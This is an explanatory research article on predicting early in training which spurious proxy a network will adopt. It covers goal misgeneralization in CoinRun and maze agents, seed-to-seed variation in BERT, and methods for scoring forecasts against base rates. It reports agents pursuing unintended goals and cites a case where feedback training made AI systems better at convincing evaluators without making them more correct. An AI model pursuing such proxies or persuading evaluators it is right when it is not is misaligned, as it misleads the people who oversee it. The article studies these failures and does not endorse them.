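# Predicting from early training which spurious proxy a network will adopt

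## What a spurious proxy is and what predicting one would mean

A spurious proxy is a feature or goal that correlates with reward, or with the correct label, during training but is not what the designer intended. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The trained agents finished these levels reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They had learned something closer to "move right" than to "get the coin", and training had not penalised this because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

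CoinRun agents learn by reinforcement learning. The network acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and everything else gives 0. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The training distribution is the set of situations that training draws on, with the frequency of each. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 generated levels, which differed in layout but always had the coin in the same place. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test.

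This failure is called goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent, in situations unlike those of training, earns low reward because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward function from the one it trained on. (An agent that runs into obstacles in new levels has failed in a more ordinary way, since its capability did not carry over.) Langosco and colleagues formalize the distinction by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through the environment, that a goal-seeking policy produced it or that an arbitrary rule from observations to actions did. If goal-seeking explains the path better and reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-seeking, and 0.07 for the path of a policy that had memorised one route. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*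 (2026) points out that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the coin experiment from goal misspecification, in which the developer supplies an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly. Forecasters face much the same problem in both cases, because more than one goal would have earned the reward and the system learned only one of them.

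Moving the coin is a conflict test, a test in which the candidate proxies lead to different answers or actions, so that behaviour shows which one the model follows. Such a test can distinguish only between proxies that predict different behaviour in it. With the coin moved, "run right" and "run to the end wall" still predict the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached this wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the model that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, which suggests that two components of one trained model can hold different proxies.

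Reward alone does not rule out such proxies, and a theorem by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, shows why. Total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's true reward. In the remaining levels, the best policies for the proxy are also best for the true goal. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere therefore loses nothing in those levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it, so if α is no larger than ε, this policy counts as a success. It can still do badly in deployment, where levels in which the proxy reduces true reward may be common. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how often it happens, because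 it does not address which of the acceptable policies training tends to find. A forecast would need to include that information.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization rely on very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests (the proxy in another of the 2022 games). This is a serious objection to inferring a risk of catastrophe from CoinRun. It is a weaker objection to studying forecasting in simple systems, because researchers can retrain them hundreds of times. Still, a forecasting method that works on small agents may not work on large models.

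### Recipe, run and seed

The training recipe is everything the developer fixes before training: the architecture, the starting model, the data, the reward and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each update. A run is one execution of a recipe. A random number generator supplies whatever the recipe leaves open, and the seed is the number used to start the generator.

What the seed controls depends on the kind of training. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small language models with the same code, data and hyperparameters, and used the seed to vary the initial weights and how documents were batched. Researchers can also give each source of randomness its own seed. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues combined five seeds for the initial weights with three for the data order, giving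 15 runs of each recipe. These sources are harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because the seed affects which levels the agent meets and which actions it samples, and those actions determine what it experiences next. No one can therefore specify the complete data order before the run starts.

Some of these choices affect what a model learns, although none of them looks as if it should. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found that pipelines identical except for the seed can yield models that rely on different shortcuts. If misleading data were the only problem, they argue, such models should show the same defects in deployment.

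Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun behaviour as consistent across several seeds, so anyone who had seen a few runs could have guessed the next. Forecasting becomes difficult, and interesting, when runs of the same recipe adopt different proxies. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the preferred proxy changed when maze agents were retrained with only a different seed.

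### The question Hebbar and Hubinger asked

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) posed the forecasting question in its present form in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent ends up with the wrong proxy in 50% of training runs. Can one pause a run early and predict which version of the agent will result?

They ask it as part of a longer inquiry into path dependence, which they define as the "sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of the training process" and its dynamics. How much path dependence there is bears on whether safety checks made during training still hold at the end. Hebbar and Hubinger are careful to say that the term covers a bundle of properties which they suspect go together and have not shown to. Three of them matter for prediction:

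- **Variance across runs.** Train several times with different seeds. How much do the final models differ, in behaviour on new inputs and in internal structure?
- **Stability of clusters.** Suppose the final models fall into a few distinct groups, such as colour-followers and shape-followers. If the groups are stable, a run enters one early and stays. A small nudge to its weights fades as training continues, while a large enough push moves the run into the other group for good.
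- **Predictive power of the mid-training model.** Given that runs differ, does inspecting a half-trained model reveal how it will turn out?

These are easy to confuse. Runs may differ greatly at the end even if nothing midway through training predicts how. Hebbar and Hubinger sketch a case in which two rival structures look settled until a component that forms late in training destroys both. Prediction also doesn't require stability. If every run that followed colour at step 1,000 switched to shape by the end, the early reading would predict the outcome perfectly for anyone who knew about the switch. Prediction needs a regular connection between early and late training, and persistence is only the simplest kind.

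How much models vary between seeds also depends on what one measures. Van der Wal and colleagues analysed fifty runs and found that, within each model size, accuracy on standard tests was much the same from seed to seed, with two outliers. But on individual questions, two models that differed only in seed agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with similar scores may therefore still follow different rules.

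### What a forecaster can look at, and what there is to forecast

Before training starts, a forecaster can study how well each candidate feature predicts the reward or label, how simple it is, and how readily networks of this type learn it. The recipe determines all of these properties, so a forecaster who knows nothing else must make the same prediction for every run of that recipe.

The initial weights and the data order differ between runs. In supervised learning, where the data do not depend on the model's actions, these two and any other random draws determine the whole run if the arithmetic repeats exactly. In a sense, then, they already settle which proxy the network will adopt before training starts. The difficulty is working out which one with less computation than training the model would take. The first gradients may show which feature the network is starting to use, because they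 combine the initial weights with the first batches of data. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would reduce the training error fastest. Later in training, one can run a conflict test on checkpoints, the saved copies of a partly trained model, or examine their internal activity. Other things equal, each later checkpoint should be a better guide than the one before, but it is less useful as a forecast because more of the training is already done, and testing the model at the last step is an evaluation of the finished model.

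These sources support two kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. "70% of runs will follow colour" is a forecast about a training recipe. Checking it means training many runs and measuring the share that follow colour, which is the colour proxy's base rate. "This run will follow colour" is a forecast about one run. Either can succeed without the other. A theory of features might predict the 70% exactly without identifying which runs make up that share, and someone with no theory might find a measurement at step 500 that correctly predicts which runs will follow colour.

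A forecast about one run has to beat the base rate, and how much room there is for that can be worked out. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If a share *p* of runs follows colour and the forecaster says *p* every time, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

A perfect forecaster scores 0, so *p*(1 − *p*) is the most a forecaster could gain by looking at the individual run. With a base rate of 70%, that is 0.21. The possible gain peaks at 0.25 when runs split evenly, so the 50% in Hebbar and Hubinger's question makes for the cleanest test. At 99% it is about 0.01, and a method that predicts 99 runs in 100 correctly has shown nothing beyond what we already knew from the recipe.

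Li and colleagues trained networks to classify strings of parentheses, and their results illustrate both situations. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, counting the opening and closing marks or checking that they nest properly. Networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule, on any seed, so knowing the recipe was enough to rule it out. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the hyperparameters and the seed, so knowing their depth was not enough to predict which one they would learn.

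### Simplicity or accident

People have held two expectations about the answer since at least 2022, when Hubinger set out both in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*

On the first view, training finds the simplest model that fits the data, and every run reaches it regardless of its path. Hubinger's evidence includes grokking, in which a network trained on an arithmetic task makes little progress for a very long time and then converges on the exact algorithm. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent is about as likely to arrive at a given model as random sampling of initial weights is, when only the weights that fit the data are kept. He gives the example of a network trained to distinguish blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped at test time, he says, it always classifies by colour. If training generally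 works this way, a forecaster needs to know only the candidate features.

The opposite expectation is that small accidents early in training decide the outcome, because a feature learned slightly sooner takes over the job a rival would have done. As evidence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised quite differently after further training on identical data, and reinforcement learning, where the same set-up can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If this is right, studying the features would give at best a base rate for each proxy. Predicting the result of a particular run would require looking at the run itself. How early that could help depends on how soon the accidents stop affecting the outcome, or on whether training is chaotic.

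Hubinger leaned "a little bit" towards the first view and called both live possibilities. His evidence for simplicity is weaker when two proxies are about equally simple, which is the case that matters here. Grokking, in which a network replaces a clumsy solution with a neat one, doesn't show which of two such proxies a network will adopt. The sampling result, taken at face value, gives a probability for each model, so if two proxies are equally probable, the seed will decide between them and the runs will split evenly. "Simplest" is also hard to define. Li and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights that one would expect to favour simple solutions, pushed two-layer networks towards the nesting rule and one- and three-layer networks towards counting.

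Much of the evidence for the accident view is only evidence that results vary between runs. Copies of BERT differ at the end of training, but this does not establish that anything early in training made them differ. A reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's post offered more direct evidence. In a small network trained on toy data, a penalty on the weights, applied for roughly the first 100 steps and then switched off, changed the learned boundary between classes for at least 5,000 steps. However, the penalty is a deliberate change to the training recipe and a much larger disturbance than a new seed.

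Hubinger also allows for a range of possibilities between these two views, and for a world in which similar runs converge and early training is also informative. Robert Kirk, commenting on the path-dependence post, thought it more likely that some training processes are highly path-dependent and others are not, and Hubinger agreed. If so, the question has no general answer, and researchers have to study each training recipe separately, starting by counting how many of its runs end in each outcome.

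## Finding out which proxy each run adopted, and how often runs differ

To count how often runs differ, researchers need a rule for deciding which proxy each run adopted. They can't use training reward to decide, because a network can earn it by following any of the candidate proxies. The rule also affects how forecasts are scored, since a wrong label can make a correct prediction count as an error.

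### Labelling a run

Labelling starts with a list of candidate proxies, and experiments by Langosco and colleagues suggest several kinds to include. An agent may have learned to move in a direction that usually leads to the reward, as in CoinRun, or to go where the reward usually is. It may also look for a visual feature that the rewarded object shares with other objects, or pursue something that is only a means to the reward. For example, in a maze with twice as many keys as chests, agents that had trained to open chests went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. The list should also include the intended goal, and it may still be incomplete.

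The candidate proxies then need conflict tests, which use levels where pursuing the proxy can reduce the true reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these distinguishing levels. In one of their environments, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. A mouse heading for the top left corner and a mouse heading for the cheese take the same route if the cheese is in that corner, but usually take different routes if it is anywhere else.

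A good conflict test for labelling runs uses levels in which no policy is optimal for both candidates, so that any competent behaviour counts against at least one of them. A level can be distinguishing without meeting this condition. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them. This level is distinguishing because a mouse heading for the corner could take the other route and miss the cheese. But if the mouse took the route with the cheese, an observer couldn't tell which it was after.

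An agent may reach the wrong object by wandering, so the tester also has to check that it is still competent. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents died or got stuck on levels like those of training, but an agent might handle such levels well and still fail when it meets an unfamiliar object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence in the conflict test itself, by counting the steps an agent took to reach either of two objects. Their trained agents averaged 4 steps, and an agent moving at random averaged 96. An average can still mislead, because an agent that goes straight to an object in most levels and gets stuck in the rest could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this happen.

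Agents also reach objects by accident. To allow for this in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the right-hand end ran into it slightly more often than that, so they had not ignored it completely. Ramanauskas and Şimşek made a similar correction by testing an agent with an invisible object and a yellow line, which it had trained to reach. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it.

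This correction changes how to read the numbers in between. If an agent aims for the line in a share *w* of episodes and for the gem in the rest, and hits the wrong object first 20% of the time, it will reach the line first in a share

*s* = 0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.6*w*

of episodes. An agent that reaches the line first 35% of the time is therefore aiming for it in only a quarter of episodes. A share well above 80% needs another explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw such shares in some agents that had trained on a red line and then had to choose between a red line and a blue or green one. They suggest that the agents were avoiding the unfamiliar line, perhaps because they took it for a wall. (The 20% figure comes from one agent on one kind of maze, so another environment would need its own measurement.)

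Finally, the labels have to include "mixed" and "neither". One agent can follow different proxies in different situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls of a maze and the mouse's starting point fixed while they tried the cheese in 122 positions, and some trained agents found it in only part of the maze. "Mixed" is the accurate label for such an agent. A mixed result can also mean that the list of candidate proxies is too short. For example, a competent agent that picks each of two objects half the time might be going to whichever is nearer, which researchers could check by varying the distances. "Neither" covers agents that pursue something off the list and agents that have stopped functioning in the test. Researchers should record these separately, because an agent that wanders at random hasn't adopted a proxy to forecast.

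### What a thousand maze agents had learned

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They started from an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made them choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Over 102 episodes, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agents chose the gem 89% of the time. The natural conclusion is that they had learned to follow colour, not shape.

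This test had problems. The software shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time, so an agent that chose the gem often could not see the line. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line used in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. The maze was always 5 × 5 squares and had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, and reaching either object ended the episode. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of about 40 hours.

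They trained 100 agents on the yellow line for 10 million steps each, changing only the seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several showed no preference but were still competent. When the line was green, many agents preferred it, although others still went for the gem. When the line was blue, some agents were no longer competent.

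These were the same agents, and in every test one object had the right shape and the other had the right colour. A fixed preference for colour or for shape would have given the same answer each time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for the explanation in how the network receives colour. It receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same reward whichever it uses.

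The consequences are easiest to see on a plain black background, where an object is invisible in any channel in which its value is zero:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

An agent that relies entirely on the green channel can get different labels from two tests without changing. If it is offered a red line and a yellow gem, it sees only the gem and goes there, so the tester records "colour". If it is offered a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both. The line looks exactly as it did in training, so the agent may well choose it, in which case the tester records "shape". An agent that relies on the red channel would tend to get the opposite labels.

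So an apparent preference for shape can be partly a preference for a channel, because the channel determines which objects an agent can choose between. But an agent that can see both the green line and the gem in its channel still needs some reason to choose the line. The two differ only in shape in that channel, so whatever the agent has learned about shape can affect its choice.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that red and green lines had given such different results in the first experiment because the colours in the background textures were not evenly spread over the three channels. To test this, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the two results were much more alike. They then made each agent choose between a red line and a green line, which gives a rough measure of the channel it relies on. About as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference,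 which suggests that these agents used both channels.

If channels explain the original result, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because they see the red line poorly or not at all. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the second (R² = 0.56), which Ramanauskas and Şimşek call reasonably strong but weaker than they had expected. One agent, named Agent-8894 for its seed, preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. Its first preference suggests that it relied on green, but an agent relying only on green would have preferred the gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned the shape and also had a milder preference for green.

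Another experiment does not fit the channel account at all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one channel. Since the agents had no choice of channel, they expected no goal misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this. The channel account therefore explains part of the behaviour well, but some of what decides between colour and shape remains unidentified.

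### What wrong candidates do to a forecast

A base rate measured with one pair of objects can't safely be applied to another pair. A forecaster who used the labels "colour" and "shape" without knowing about channels would have measured a high base rate for colour in tests with a red line and a much lower one in tests with a green line, even though the agents were the same.

Individual runs would also have looked less predictable than they were. An early sign that a network was relying on the green channel might forecast its later choices well, but a forecaster measuring sensitivity to shape would miss it and might conclude that the outcome was random. Labels that are wrong at random also make runs look less predictable. If 10% of labels are wrong, someone who knows every run's real proxy can at best give 90% probability to the corresponding label. Their expected Brier score is then 0.9 ×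 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, rather than 0.

The most serious error comes from using the label to predict behaviour in a new situation. An agent that relies on the green channel chooses a green line over a yellow gem and gets the label "shape". One would then expect it to choose a blue line over a yellow gem too. But on a black background the blue line is invisible in the green channel, so the agent should choose the gem. A forecast that this run will follow shape could therefore match the label and still be wrong about what the agent does in the new situation.

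Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the agents trained on black backgrounds in 14 different set-ups, changing one property at a time, and found that the labels differed. No single conflict test could have exposed the problem. If an agent's label changes when the tester changes something that should be irrelevant to both candidates, at least one candidate is probably wrong.

To look for rare behaviour, they also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. The line is visible in all three colour channels, so there are more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Two others did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, as if they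 ignored the blue channel. Only the seed differed between these runs.

A search through 512 agents and 22 measurements of each will turn up some strange patterns by luck, so findings like these need caution. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. Its preferences were all between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek regard the circular pattern as almost certainly a statistical artefact. The strong preference of Agent-439 is harder to attribute to chance, because the standard error of a share measured over 1,000 levels is at most 1.6 percentage points.

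### Differences between runs of language models

Large differences between seeds also occur outside small mazes. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, an already trained model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) in 100 separate runs to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT that gives the answer.

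The spurious proxy here is word overlap. A model can do well in training by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. McCoy and colleagues used a conflict test with pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but the second sentence does not follow. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the pairs with subject and object swapped, they scored between 0% and 66%, averaging 19%. Guessing would have given 50%, so most of these models were following the overlap proxy, not just failing to understand the sentences.

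The test set also included sentences for which word overlap gives the right answer, and every model got at least 93% of those right. These sentences are a useful control because a model that always answered "does not follow" would get a perfect score on the conflict test without knowing any grammar. How much the runs varied also depended on the type of sentence. When the first sentence was in the passive ("the senators were helped by the managers"), every model scored between 0% and 4%. That left almost no variation between runs to predict, whereas the swapped sentences left a great deal.

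The 100 models scored between 5% and 55% across all the sentences that don't copy an unbroken stretch of the original and on which word overlap gives the wrong answer. With scores this spread out, it isn't obvious how to separate models that follow the proxy from models that don't. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and colleagues which suggests that the division is real. They found that sorting the models by these scores gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by the shape of the training error around their weights. Within a group, one can move from one model's weights to another's without the error rising much, but moving between groups means passing through weights with higher error. This agreement between behaviour and internal structure supports the labels better than a cut-off chosen by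 eye would.

Smaller differences between runs may come more from the test than from the models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, on a task that involves no conflict test. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The estimated standard deviation of the true error rate, over all possible test questions, was only 0.21 points, so most of the apparent difference between these runs came from which questions happened to be in the test. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs really did differ. The 66-point gap on swapped sentences is far outside this range, but anyone who wants to forecast which runs will score one point higher should first check that such a difference would persist on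 other test questions.

### When the average describes no run

If runs choose shape 50% of the time on average, half the runs may follow shape and half colour, or every run may choose each about half the time. In the first case there is much to predict about individual runs, but in the second there is almost nothing, because the runs barely differ. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that researchers often overlook this distinction because they usually train only one or a few models of each size.

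In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the models' average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped when the successful cluster became the larger one. Someone who trained a single model at each size might see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

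They repeated the exercise with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Training such a model from scratch 80 times takes a lot of compute, so they reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values in 80 different ways and continued training. The new data were mostly news articles, but 10% were multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some of the models ended near 0% on MMLU because they did not answer in the required format. Others scored 25%, the score for guessing, or higher. The average falls between these clusters and describes hardly any of the models. Scores also split on a grammar conflict test, where six-layer models mostly scored 100% or 0%, although three-layer models clustered around 70%.

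Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they used measures that change smoothly, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, so the two peaks don't come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. For the 10% mixture, they also applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, and it rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). But the loss on the training task as a whole had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so monitoring the loss, the usual measure of training progress, would not have revealed the split.

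The advice from these experiments to plot the results of all the runs before choosing labels also applies to proxies. If the plot has two separate peaks, almost any cut-off between them gives the same labels. If it has one broad peak, the labels depend heavily on the cut-off, and it makes more sense to forecast the score itself. Not all of the experiments are about proxies, though. A model that fails to produce a multiple-choice answer hasn't adopted a rival goal, and resetting two layers is not the same as starting again with a new seed.

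The base rate can also change a lot with the training setup. When Zhao and colleagues used a model three times as large with the same 10% mixture, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. Predicting these scores from the smaller model's two clusters would have worked poorly.

Psychologists have a similar labelling problem with rats. If a lever appears in the cage just before food arrives, some rats, known as sign-trackers, mostly go to the lever, and others, known as goal-trackers, go to the food tray. Iliescu, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning*, split 16 rats at the median, which puts eight in each group however they behave. The label can also depend on when the rats are assessed. *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience* describes rats that would have counted as goal-trackers after 10 sessions but were sign-trackers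 by the end of training. The model in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* predicts that shorter intervals between trials will increase goal-tracking in the population, because the rats have less time to visit the empty tray and learn to expect nothing there. Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*, found, as predicted, that longer intervals produced more sign-tracking. Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, reproduced the shift with 20 simulated rats, but they randomly set how much each rat relied on each of two learning systems. Their model therefore predicts how the group will change but assumes the differences between individuals. Rats also differ biologically before the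 experiment starts, and breeders can select for either tendency, whereas two runs of one training recipe differ only in their random choices.

### Scoring a forecast against the base rate

An invented example shows how to score a forecast of individual runs. Suppose that 100 runs of a recipe have finished and that conflict tests label 70 of them "colour" and 30 "shape". Early in training, a forecaster took a reading of each run and flagged 70 as future colour-followers and 30 as future shape-followers. The results are:

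| | Ended with colour | Ended with shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as colour | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Flagged as shape | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The flags were right for 63 + 23 = 86 of the 100 runs. Predicting "colour" every time, without looking at any run, would have been right for 70, so the early reading gained 16 runs.

The Brier score takes account of probabilities as well. Of the runs flagged as colour, 63 out of 70 ended with colour, so the appropriate probability of colour for that group is 0.9. For the runs flagged as shape it is 7 out of 30, or about 0.233. Applying the formula *p*(1 − *p*) to each group and weighting the groups by size gives

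0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.233 × 0.767 ≈ 0.117.

Predicting the base rate of 70% for every run scores 0.21, and the early reading removes about 44% of that error. A forecaster who treated the flags as certain, giving probabilities of 1 and 0, would do worse with the same reading, scoring 0.14, because each of the 14 mistakes would add a full point of error.

A reading can also provide useful information without improving accuracy. For example, a different reading might divide the 100 runs into two groups of 50, with 45 runs ending with colour in one group and 25 in the other. "Colour" is at least as good a guess as "shape" in both groups, so accuracy stays at 70%. But the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, because the forecaster can now give colour a 90% chance in the first group and a 50% chance in the second. That would help someone decide which runs to inspect more closely.

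Another useful check is how easily luck could explain the result. In the first example, the early reading and the rule "always say colour" give different predictions only for the 30 runs flagged as shape. The reading was correct for 23 of these and wrong for 7. If each of those runs had been equally likely to adopt either proxy, the reading would have been correct for at least 23 about once in 380 attempts. With 10 runs instead of 100, the comparison would depend on about three runs and would show very little.

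The calculation above favours the forecaster because it estimates the probabilities 0.9 and 0.233 from the same runs it scores. A fairer test would estimate them on one batch of runs and score them on another. The base rate is also an estimate. If 70 of 100 runs follow colour, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 62% or 78%. The estimate is much less precise with only a few seeds. When the true rate is 70%, five runs will all follow colour about 17% of the time, and a researcher who stopped there might report that the behaviour was consistent across seeds.

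Runs that end up mixed or with neither proxy have to stay in the count. Leaving out the mixed runs after training would make the forecast look better than it was, because nobody knew at the time of the early reading which runs those would be. The forecaster can instead give a probability to each possible label, and the score adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for all of them. With two labels this doubles the numbers above, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

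Training 100 runs takes about 67 GPU hours in the simplified maze. It would have taken about 4,000 in the original environment, at 40 hours per run. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for the largest AI models, so a base rate for those models would have to be estimated without counting outcomes across many runs.

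## Forecasting from the simplicity and availability of the candidate features

A forecaster can estimate a base rate without training many runs by comparing the candidate features. Two properties to measure are a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label or reward on its own, and its availability, which is how readily a network picks it up. If all the candidates predict the label perfectly, only availability can distinguish them.

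This works only if networks favour some equally predictive features over others, and in some settings they clearly do. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation all matched the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures that combined the features in new ways, so that different features could indicate different labels. With three possible labels, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when graded by colour and 33.3% when graded by any other feature. Two of the architectures came very close to these scores. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also relied mainly on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The scores varied little over 10 random initialisations. When the researchers made colour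 uninformative, size replaced it as the main feature the networks used.

### Measuring simplicity

Colour may have won because it is the simplest of the four features, but a forecaster can use this explanation only if they can measure simplicity before finding out which feature wins. The usual theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, but no general method can compute it. As a practical substitute, Scimeca and colleagues trained ResNet20s of different widths on one feature at a time and recorded how many parameters a network needed to learn that feature with less than 1% training error.

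They also took a network that already relied on a given feature, disturbed its weights, trained it again, and recorded how large a disturbance made it switch to another feature. A feature that survives large disturbances has a wide basin of attraction, meaning that training leads to it from many different starting weights.

| Feature | Parameters needed | Rank in ResNet20's preferences | Rank by width of basin |
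|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The two measures place colour and orientation at the same extremes but order size and shape differently. Parameter counts gave the right order here, but four features are too few to show that parameter counts usually do.

Another measure takes less compute because it doesn't require training the network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fed images to untrained networks and measured how well a linear decoder, a classifier that only takes weighted sums, could read each feature from the networks' internal activity. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture, and the order was the same in two architectures. They then trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. After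 training, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture, so the order in the untrained networks predicted which feature would be easier to decode after training. The less decodable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

A network may not use all the information that can be decoded from it, so in another experiment Hermann and Lampinen measured use directly by making one feature uninformative at test time. The inputs were lists of 32 ones and zeros. A network could extract the easy feature from half of the list with a weighted sum. The hard feature, in the other half, required an exclusive-or (XOR). The XOR of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so neither bit alone predicts the result. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The networks still relied more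 on the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time, so ranking the features by predictivity would have given the wrong forecast.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

In ordinary photographs, it is hard to tell whether a network uses the background because the background predicts the label well or because it fills most of the picture. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made artificial data in which they could vary a feature's predictiveness and availability independently. They call the intended feature the core feature and the more available but less predictive one the shortcut.

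Each example belongs to one of two classes and has two hidden numbers, one for each feature. Each number comes from a bell curve centred above zero for one class and equally far below zero for the other, so its sign is a clue to the class. Moving the centres further from zero makes the sign a better clue, which raises the feature's predictivity. A predictivity of 90% requires centres 1.28 standard deviations from zero.

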